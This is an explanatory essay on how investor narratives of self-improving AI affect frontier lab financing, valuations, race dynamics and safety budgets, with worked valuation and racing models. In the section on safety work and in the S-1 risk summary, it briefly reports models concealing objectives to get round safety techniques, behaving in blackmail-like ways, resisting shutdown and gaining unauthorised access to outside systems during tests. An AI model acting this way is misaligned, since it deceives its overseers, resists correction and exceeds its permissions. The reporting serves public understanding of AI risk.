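# How investor narratives of imminent self-improving AI shape lab incentives and safety spending

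## How frontier AI labs are financed and what safety work costs them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are among the best known. Their largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Anthropic still took in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. Investors made up the difference.

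Labs appeal to those investors partly through the self-improvement narrative, the claim that AI will soon take over the work of improving AI and that early leaders will gain a lasting advantage. Observers disagree about how this claim and the money it helps raise affect safety. The money can pay for safety researchers, but it can also come from people who want the lab to move quickly.

### Recursive self-improvement and its degrees

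Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and train better AI systems, which then do that work better still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. The company says that it has not reached this stage and that doing so is not inevitable. AI can take over some of a lab's work without reaching that point, so it helps to distinguish between degrees of automation.

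The most advanced of these changes is in writing code. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

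Running experiments is harder for a model. A person sets a goal and a way to score it, and the AI tries changes, reads the results and tries again. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. These speedups do not carry over to full-sized training runs, but they are a fair way to compare models.

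There is less evidence that AI can direct research by choosing which questions to pursue and which results to trust. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

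In a full loop, each version would build the next with no people involved. Automating all of the work could speed it up much more than automating nearly all of it, because the slowest part of a process limits the whole, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the work fifty times faster and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, the whole process would go about 8.5 times faster, and it could never go more than 10 times faster, however fast the AI became. At Anthropic, human review of code already became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it. Without people in the process, that limit would disappear and the availability of compute would largely set the pace, which is why the idea matters so much to anyone deciding whether to pay for more compute.

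Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI, in a December 2025 post, described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

### Where the money comes from

Labs draw on six main kinds of finance, and the people who provide them want different things at different times.

| Source | What the lab gets | What the provider expects | When |
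|---|---|---|---|
| Venture equity | Cash for new shares in a private company | Shares worth many times their cost | At a sale or stock market listing, often years later |
| Convertible notes | A loan | Shares on agreed terms, or repayment | At a later funding round, a listing or the loan's due date |
| Cloud and chip partners | Compute, cash or deferred bills | Payment for compute, and often a gain on shares | Regular fees over several years; the gain on shares later |
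| Debt raised by data-centre builders | Capacity to rent without borrowing to build it | Interest and principal, out of the lab's rent | Fixed dates over the life of the loan |
| Public shares | Cash from stock market investors | A higher share price | Any trading day |
| Customers | Revenue | A product that works | At once |

Anthropic is the easiest lab to examine because in October 2026 it published an S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by then, including $65 billion in a single round in May. Most of that money was unspent. Tully counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand.

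Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of that to an accounting charge on convertible notes. For example, a lender might give a company $1 billion in exchange for the right to shares then worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, the company owes shares worth $3 billion and must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it has paid no cash. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million.

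Cloud and chip companies are suppliers, lenders and shareholders at once. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts attached to Anthropic's S-1. Broadcom, which designs chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest compounded quarterly, or about 9.3% a year. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Amazon also accepted a 12% cap on its stake. Cloud companies also bring in customers, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run.

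Much of the borrowing behind AI does not appear as the labs' own debt. When a lab leases a data centre, its partner often pays for the chips and other equipment, which Tully puts at around 80% of the cost. If the partner borrows to do this, it offers lenders the lab's future rent as the source of repayment. The lab takes on a compute commitment, which is a contract or lease that obliges it to pay for capacity over several years. Anthropic's commitments run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has also begun to buy the chips itself for some data centres that other companies operate.

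On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on the stock market, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares lower.

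Google DeepMind needs outside backers less because its parent company makes large profits from other businesses. But Google also announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for AI.

Few of these providers need recursive self-improvement to happen. Customers need a model that works today. Lenders to data-centre builders need the tenant to pay rent, and they earn nothing extra if the lab comes to dominate the world economy. Shareholders would earn more, and the price they pay for shares depends heavily on how they expect AI to develop.

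### Why a lab's price depends on beliefs

A company is worth the profits it will make, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the profits of each coming year and r is the yearly return that investors demand, then:

V = π₁/(1 + r) + π₂/(1 + r)² + π₃/(1 + r)³ + …

For a frontier lab, almost all of V comes from the later terms. Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.8 billion and, according to Mowshowitz, an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That implies a profit of about $1.85 billion before items such as employees' share awards. The stock market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, an amount Anthropic would need well over 200 years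 to earn at its third-quarter rate of profit.

Investors may expect rapid growth in an ordinary software business. First-half revenue was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and a few more years of growth at even a fraction of that rate would make the valuation look very different. Some investors may instead be paying for a small chance of a much larger payoff.

If investors believe a company has a 5% chance of becoming worth $20 trillion by being first to build a self-improving AI, and will otherwise be worth nothing, they will price it at 0.05 × $20 trillion, or $1 trillion. If they raise their estimate to 6%, the price rises by $200 billion to $1.2 trillion, even if the company has no new customers or products. If they instead lower it from 5% to 4%, the price falls to $800 billion.

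A lab's valuation also depends on how soon investors expect the outcome. For investors who want a 15% yearly return, the 5% chance is worth about $250 billion today if the outcome is ten years away and about $660 billion if it is three years away. A lab that persuades investors that self-improvement is near therefore raises its valuation, even if they don't think it has become more likely.

Real share prices do move on this scale. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Between the opening and the close, the company lost about $260 billion in value. In the example, a fall in the believed chance from 5% to 3.7% would have the same effect. Only about 5% of the company's shares were on sale, and first-day prices are often erratic for that sort of reason, so the drop doesn't show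 that buyers changed their views on recursive self-improvement. It does show that a company's market value can change by very large sums while the underlying business stays the same.

### What safety work is, and its three costs

Safety spending is the money, staff and compute a lab devotes to alignment research, testing, monitoring, security and misuse prevention. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models pursue what their developers intend. Testers check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives people or evades control. Monitoring means watching what models do once they are in use, including inside the lab. Security work is meant to keep intruders from stealing or tampering with a model, and misuse prevention to keep customers from using it for crimes such as hacking. Several labs also publish a safety framework,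 which sets out the tests and safeguards they require before training or releasing a more capable model.

Safety work gets harder as models improve. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Claude also does a growing share of the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect its misalignment. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had got round them before, according to *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026).

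Safety work takes money, most visibly for salaries, and it takes staff. Many of the people a lab hires for alignment research could instead be making its models more capable. Labs also lose revenue when they turn away customers who break their usage policies. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its policies. On first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion.

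Running safety tests and checking models' outputs also takes up chips that could otherwise train new models or serve paying customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute, so when capacity is short, moving a dollar's worth to safety may cost more than a dollar in lost sales. Some safety projects need very little compute. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in alignment, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Testing a frontier model at length, or monitoring everything it does, costs much more.

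The remaining cost is the revenue a lab loses when testing delays the release of a finished model. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, four extra weeks of testing would cost roughly $500 million. That estimate leaves out the effect on competition, which may matter more. Anthropic argues that if one lab paused alone, the main effect would be to change which lab is ahead. For investors and labs that accept the self-improvement narrative, a few weeks could decide who gets a permanent lead.

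### The question in causal form

Judging how investors' belief in imminent self-improvement affects labs requires comparing them with hypothetical labs that have the same technology and leaders with the same convictions, but whose investors expect AI to be only a profitable software business. Fundraising and quick model releases are not enough to show the belief's effect, because a leap in what AI can do would encourage investors and speed up releases. A small safety budget is not enough either, since a poorer lab might have a smaller one. Without the belief, labs would have less money but also less pressure to be first, and these two changes could push safety in opposite directions.

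One view is that investment weakens safety, because investors who expect the leading lab to keep its lead reward speed and punish delay. Another is that investment pays for safety, because only a well-funded lab can afford the researchers, compute and time. A third is that investors follow the technology and do not drive it, so labs would release models and protect against their dangers much as they do now, even without pressure from investors.

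## What investors have been told about self-improving AI, and what they have paid

The idea of a self-improving machine is decades older than the companies that now raise money on it. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine by the end of the twentieth century.

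Good's argument alone does not show that a lab is a good investment. If every company's AI improved itself at about the same pace, competition would push down prices and customers would get most of the benefit. A lab's shares become extremely valuable only if the first company to succeed can stay ahead of the rest.

DeepMind's founders were among the first to raise money for general AI. When they started the company in London in 2010, they had no product and proposed to build a general learning machine first and find uses for it later. Their early backers included Peter Thiel's venture firm. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, had approached Thiel at a conference on superhuman AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The investors profited without any machine improving itself, because Google wanted the researchers and their methods.

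In a 2023 fundraising deck that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Those years have now come, and the lead has changed hands. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), investors once saw Anthropic as an underdog to OpenAI but valued it above OpenAI for the first time in May 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to users disliking several of its new models. The prediction looks better if it meant that a few leading labs would pull away from everyone else, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have the strongest public models.

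### Forecasts with dates

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published two internal goals: an automated research "intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet them. He also put OpenAI's computing plans at about $1.4 trillion. That was far more than the company could pay for out of its revenue at the time, and the goals gave investors a reason to supply the rest.

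Anthropic's best-known forecast came from co-founder Jack Clark. In early May 2026 Clark said there was at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Later that month Anthropic raised $65 billion. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and on 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote.

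The June article was more cautious than Clark's forecast. Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because adding compute and data does not produce good research judgment, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work of building AI while people still choose the direction and judge the results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their successors themselves. Anthropic thought the first unlikely and said the evidence pointed to the second. It was least certain about how alignment would turn out in the third, where small faults in one model could compound as it built the next.

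Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of pausing AI development, a narrower position than the call for a global pause that news reports attributed to it. It expected to slow down or stop if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it, but it did not propose to stop alone. It also warned that labs would have an enormous incentive to cheat on an agreement, "because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". An investor could read that warning as a reason to back a lab that keeps going.

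Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the timing of Anthropic's June article had led some observers to ask whether the company was stirring up excitement before its listing. The article cannot have raised the price in the May funding round, which came before it, and Anthropic had been making a similar case to investors since at least 2023. But a company could have published the forecast in June either because it sincerely believed it or only because it wanted a higher share price, so the timing does not show which. Some of the content would be odd in a sales pitch, though, such as the warning that Anthropic's productivity figures were too high and the offer to stop work on its main product under certain conditions.

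### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

The S-1 of 26 October 2026 is better evidence of what investors heard, because buyers can sue a company over misleading statements in the document it uses to sell shares. US law protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. Lawyers therefore have good reason to tone down promises and list every risk they can think of.

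After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This is a paraphrase, and the passages that journalists have quoted do not go as far. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Nolan quotes another in which the company told investors that its models now do much of its programming and more and more of its research.

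Together, these two statements come close to Mowshowitz's reading. If Anthropic needs the best models, and its models increasingly build the next ones, a lab that falls behind in automating research will probably fall behind in the market too. But that is an inference about competition, not a promise that full recursive self-improvement will arrive or that Anthropic will achieve it first.

Anthropic's founders used grander language. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes the company's prediction of an "age of miracles" and its warning of "existential risks to society". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders' letter to prospective shareholders, in which they wrote that to build AI "is to harness cognition itself".

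Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its filing to risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It said that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, although Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. It also warned that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

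Anthropic also warned that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because the filing contains far more about AI disasters than any earlier one, but much less than a reader would expect from a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

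These warnings may do little to lower the share price, because if AI killed everyone, shareholders would be no worse off than people who had never bought a share. Smaller disasters give investors more reason to pay less, because a lawsuit or government ban could make the shares worthless while their owners are still alive.

### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. When it listed on 19 November, investors bought $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, which implies a value of about $1.5 trillion. The two sales came to $146 billion in six months. Some of the money from the listing may have gone to existing shareholders rather than the lab, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provided for them to sell some of their own shares.

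Comparing the company's value with its revenue shows how much of the rise in value came from sales. The table multiplies the latest quarter's revenue by four to give a yearly pace, except for May, where it uses the $47 billion Anthropic stated, as reported in *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

| Date and price | Value of the company | Yearly pace of revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
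| May 2026, private round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| 19 November, offer price of $83 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| 19 November, opening price of $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | $68 billion | 30 |
| 19 November, closing price of $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $68 billion | 26 |

Between May and the offer, the company's value rose by about 55% and its revenue by about 45%. Revenue growth can therefore explain most of the increase, even if investors became no more convinced about self-improvement, but it cannot explain the jump on the first day of trading. The November ratios are probably a little high because they use sales from July to September and the business was still growing.

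### Companies built around the idea

Investors have also backed much younger companies that have little or no revenue. Jeff Dean, previously Google's chief scientist, co-founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. In December he announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion from Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Google's parent company Alphabet and others, including more than 200 individuals (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*). It had 43 employees at the time, so it had raised about $28 million per employee.

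Dean wrote that Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents try to improve the company's models and computer systems, and that "we're starting to close the loop". He also said output per person was at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere, without saying how output was measured. The number of loops is also hard to interpret, since it does not show how many produced a useful change or how large the gains were.

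Former Anthropic researchers started Mirendil, which has raised $200 million. Recursive Superintelligence takes its name from the idea of self-improving AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company plans to release no product until it has built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025.

These investments fit only half of the self-improvement narrative. People who put money into Discovery Loop in late 2026 may well believe that AI will soon improve itself, but they can hardly believe that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 are already impossible to catch. Perhaps they think a small team with a better method can overtake a large one. They may also expect a bigger company to buy the team, as Google bought DeepMind, in which case they could profit even if AI never learns to improve itself.

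### How much self-improvement has happened

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a financial interest in what that evidence shows. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from more than 80% in May to more than 90% by September, according to the company's October filing.

AI's share of research is lower but has grown faster. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

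Other measures also show rapid change, though each has a weakness. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the typical respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation group METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May.

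METR, an outside evaluator, measures the length of task that an AI model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. This length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

Amdahl's law limits the value of such gains, because speeding up one part of a process saves little time overall if most of the time goes to other parts. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests computer programs, had sped up one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by 1%, which made the models slightly cheaper to train.

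This is good evidence that AI now speeds up building AI. It is harder to show that the gains compound, with each better model speeding up the next round by more than the last. METR's shorter doubling time is what we would expect if gains compounded, but labs were also buying much more compute over the same period. Garfinkle notes that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for developing models in the first half of 2026. An increase in spending on that scale could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

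The case for a lasting lead is even weaker. Anthropic has automated much of its own work, yet it lost ground to competitors in the third quarter. If automation gives a lab a compounding advantage, that advantage was not yet large enough to make up for a few unpopular models.

### How much of the price is the narrative

Anthropic's revenue has grown fast enough to explain a very high valuation even without recursive self-improvement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times the previous year's. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Quarterly figures, some calculated by subtracting one published total from another, show that growth surged and then slowed.

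| Quarter | Revenue | Compared with the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 1.5 times |
| January to March 2026 | $4.8 billion | 2.4 times |
| April to June 2026 | $11.5 billion | 2.4 times |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to extra computing capacity that the company rented at short notice. The loss includes costs that the adjusted 11% margin left out.

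Rolfes (2026) wrote *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, in June, before any of these accounts were public. The note summed up Anthropic as "Quality confirmed. Price pending." The accounts make it possible to work out what a buyer at $83 a share had to believe.

Suppose that Anthropic becomes an ordinary, successful software company, which in five years keeps 30% of its revenue as profit and is valued at 25 times that profit. Suppose also that investors want a return of 15% a year and the company issues no more shares. To be worth $1.5 trillion today, it would need to increase its revenue from $68 billion a year by about 43% annually, reaching about $400 billion, roughly what Alphabet took in during 2025. That would be hard for any company, but Anthropic grew by more than 43% in its latest quarter alone.

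If investors expect slower growth, something else must make up the difference. Let P be today's price, B the value today of the ordinary business and H the value today of a huge success in which self-improvement gives Anthropic a lasting lead. If p is the chance of that success, then:

P = p × H + (1 − p) × B, so p = (P − B) / (H − B)

If success is worth $20 trillion, as in the earlier example, but is five years away, H is about $9.9 trillion at a 15% yearly return.

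| Expected growth per year | Revenue in five years | Value today as an ordinary business (B) | Chance of huge success needed to justify $1.5 trillion (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $137 billion | $510 billion | 10% |
| 25% | $208 billion | $770 billion | 8% |
| 35% | $305 billion | $1.14 trillion | 4% |
| 43% | $407 billion | $1.5 trillion | 0% |

An investor who expects 25% growth and an 8% chance of a huge success from self-improvement will pay the same for a share as one who expects 43% growth and doesn't consider self-improvement. The price alone therefore cannot show which beliefs a buyer holds. The narrative accounts for nearly half of the company's value, or more than $700 billion, if buyers hold the first set of beliefs, and for none of it if they hold the second.

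The two sets of beliefs also overlap. An investor might expect 43% growth because AI is speeding up the development of better models, which customers will pay for. This is a modest form of the self-improvement narrative, since it requires neither a system that builds its successor alone nor a permanent leader. The evidence from inside Anthropic supports it much better than the full version.

Investments in companies with almost no sales show more clearly what investors will pay for the idea of self-improving AI, because these companies have little else to offer except the talent of their staff. The sums are large for new companies, but Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in its two share sales. Most of the money has gone to Anthropic, which already had tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue.

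## The case that this money weakens safety

Investors who pay for a chance of a lasting lead will lose much of their money if a rival takes that lead first. Critics of the labs argue that a company funded this way will hurry, and will cut testing, monitoring and alignment research when they slow it down. Even a careful lab with well-meaning investors may release a model earlier than it would like because it expects its rivals to do so.

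### Who holds this view

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that unusual forms of corporate governance would not be enough to change this. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, according to Time.

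Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, had resigned a month earlier. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* quotes his complaint that safety culture and processes "have taken a back seat to shiny products". David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in October 2026 with a similar complaint. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that the company is not careful enough as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

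Campaign groups put more of the blame on investors. In June 2025, Tech Oversight (2025) publicised *The OpenAI Files*, a report warning that OpenAI's planned restructuring could end the caps on investors' profits and remove legal safeguards that put public benefit ahead of investors' interests. The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, who include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build self-improving AI. They numbered more than 1,000 within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

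Anthropic disagrees. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which labs compete to be the most careful.

The former employees are better placed than the campaigners to know what happens inside a lab, but they mostly describe a race and say little about investors. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic's people were "locked in a race to get there first", which he attributed to their belief that nobody else would act responsibly. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares, so he had no financial reason to protect their price, though he still held shares in OpenAI.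 Accounts like his are good evidence that staff feel hurried, but linking that hurry to investors takes a further argument. Critics can draw on several from economics and sociology.

### How a promise becomes a deadline

Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises about a new technology turn into requirements. If researchers describe something that does not exist yet and people find the promise credible, it attracts money and staff. The funders then want to know what the project will deliver and when, so a vague hope becomes a list of specifications. Competitors start similar projects for fear of falling behind, and their work makes the original promise look more realistic. One of his examples was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

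Moore's law had a similar history. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Chip companies came to plan their factories and products around a version of this trend because each expected its competitors to keep up with it.

The same could happen at a frontier lab. The lab might tell investors that AI will be doing research by a certain date, raise money on that basis, and sign compute commitments large enough for the plan. The budget, the hiring plan and the case for the next funding round would then depend on that date, so a manager who asked for two more months of testing would be asking the company to miss it.

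Sam Altman's dated targets for automating research fit the beginning of this process, because he published them together with OpenAI's computing plans. But he acknowledged that the company might miss them, so they are less binding than a contractual deadline. They are also targets for building a system, and a lab that builds one on schedule can still take its time before releasing it. A launch that a lab moved up to keep a promise to investors would be better evidence for the mechanism.

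### A prize for coming first

Suppose two labs have models of similar quality. If one of them releases now, it has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 4% chance of causing a disaster. Three more months of testing would cut the chance of disaster to 1% but also cut the chance of finishing first to 35%. Second place is worth 100. A disaster wipes out whatever the lab would have earned and costs it another 200.

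If first place is worth 1,000, the two choices are worth:

Release now: 0.96 × (0.50 × 1,000 + 0.50 × 100) − 0.04 × 200 = 520

Test first: 0.99 × (0.35 × 1,000 + 0.65 × 100) − 0.01 × 200 = 409

The lab should release now if it cares only about its own returns. But if first place is worth only 150, releasing now is worth 112 and testing is worth 114, so the lab should test. The choice switches when first place is worth about 167. The two cases differ only in the value of first place, not in how dangerous the model is or how long testing takes, and the self-improvement narrative is a claim about that value.

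The narrative can also make second place look worse, because a company that can never catch up may end up with very little. If first place is worth 150 and second place nothing, releasing now is worth 64 and testing is worth 50. A lab can therefore rush because it fears losing, even if it does not expect an enormous reward for winning.

The 35% figure applies if the rival releases now. If the rival tested too, the labs would have even odds again. The table shows what one lab can expect in each case, assuming that a disaster hurts only the lab that causes it.

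| This lab | Its rival | If first place is worth 1,000 | If first place is worth 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases now | Releases now | 520 | 112 |
| Tests first | Releases now | 409 | 114 |
| Releases now | Tests first | 650 | 119 |
| Tests first | Tests first | 543 | 122 |

Whatever its rival does, each lab does better by testing when the prize is small and by releasing when it is large. The large prize therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs release and get 520 each, although each would get 543 if both tested.

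Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a more general race. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

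Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team gains e from being the one that owns it. The benefit of cutting safety is therefore εse/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost:

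s = μ/(en)

This holds when μ is less than en. Otherwise, every team chooses complete safety. When it holds, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, that chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving e lowers it to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because the outcome of the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

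*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to firms, for which "enmity" can simply mean losing money by coming second. The release example can be put in these terms by scoring a disaster as 0 and first place as 1. Enmity (e) is then about 0.14 with a prize of 150 and 0.75 with a prize of 1,000. For two teams and a μ of 1, that increase raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. Investors' beliefs could therefore make the race more dangerous even if the labs felt no hostility towards each other.

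Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about their own or each other's skill. With two teams and both μ and e set to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own skill, and is the same if everyone's skill is public. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the first effect, as its title indicates. Frontier labs know a good deal about each other's abilities because outside testers compare their models soon after release.

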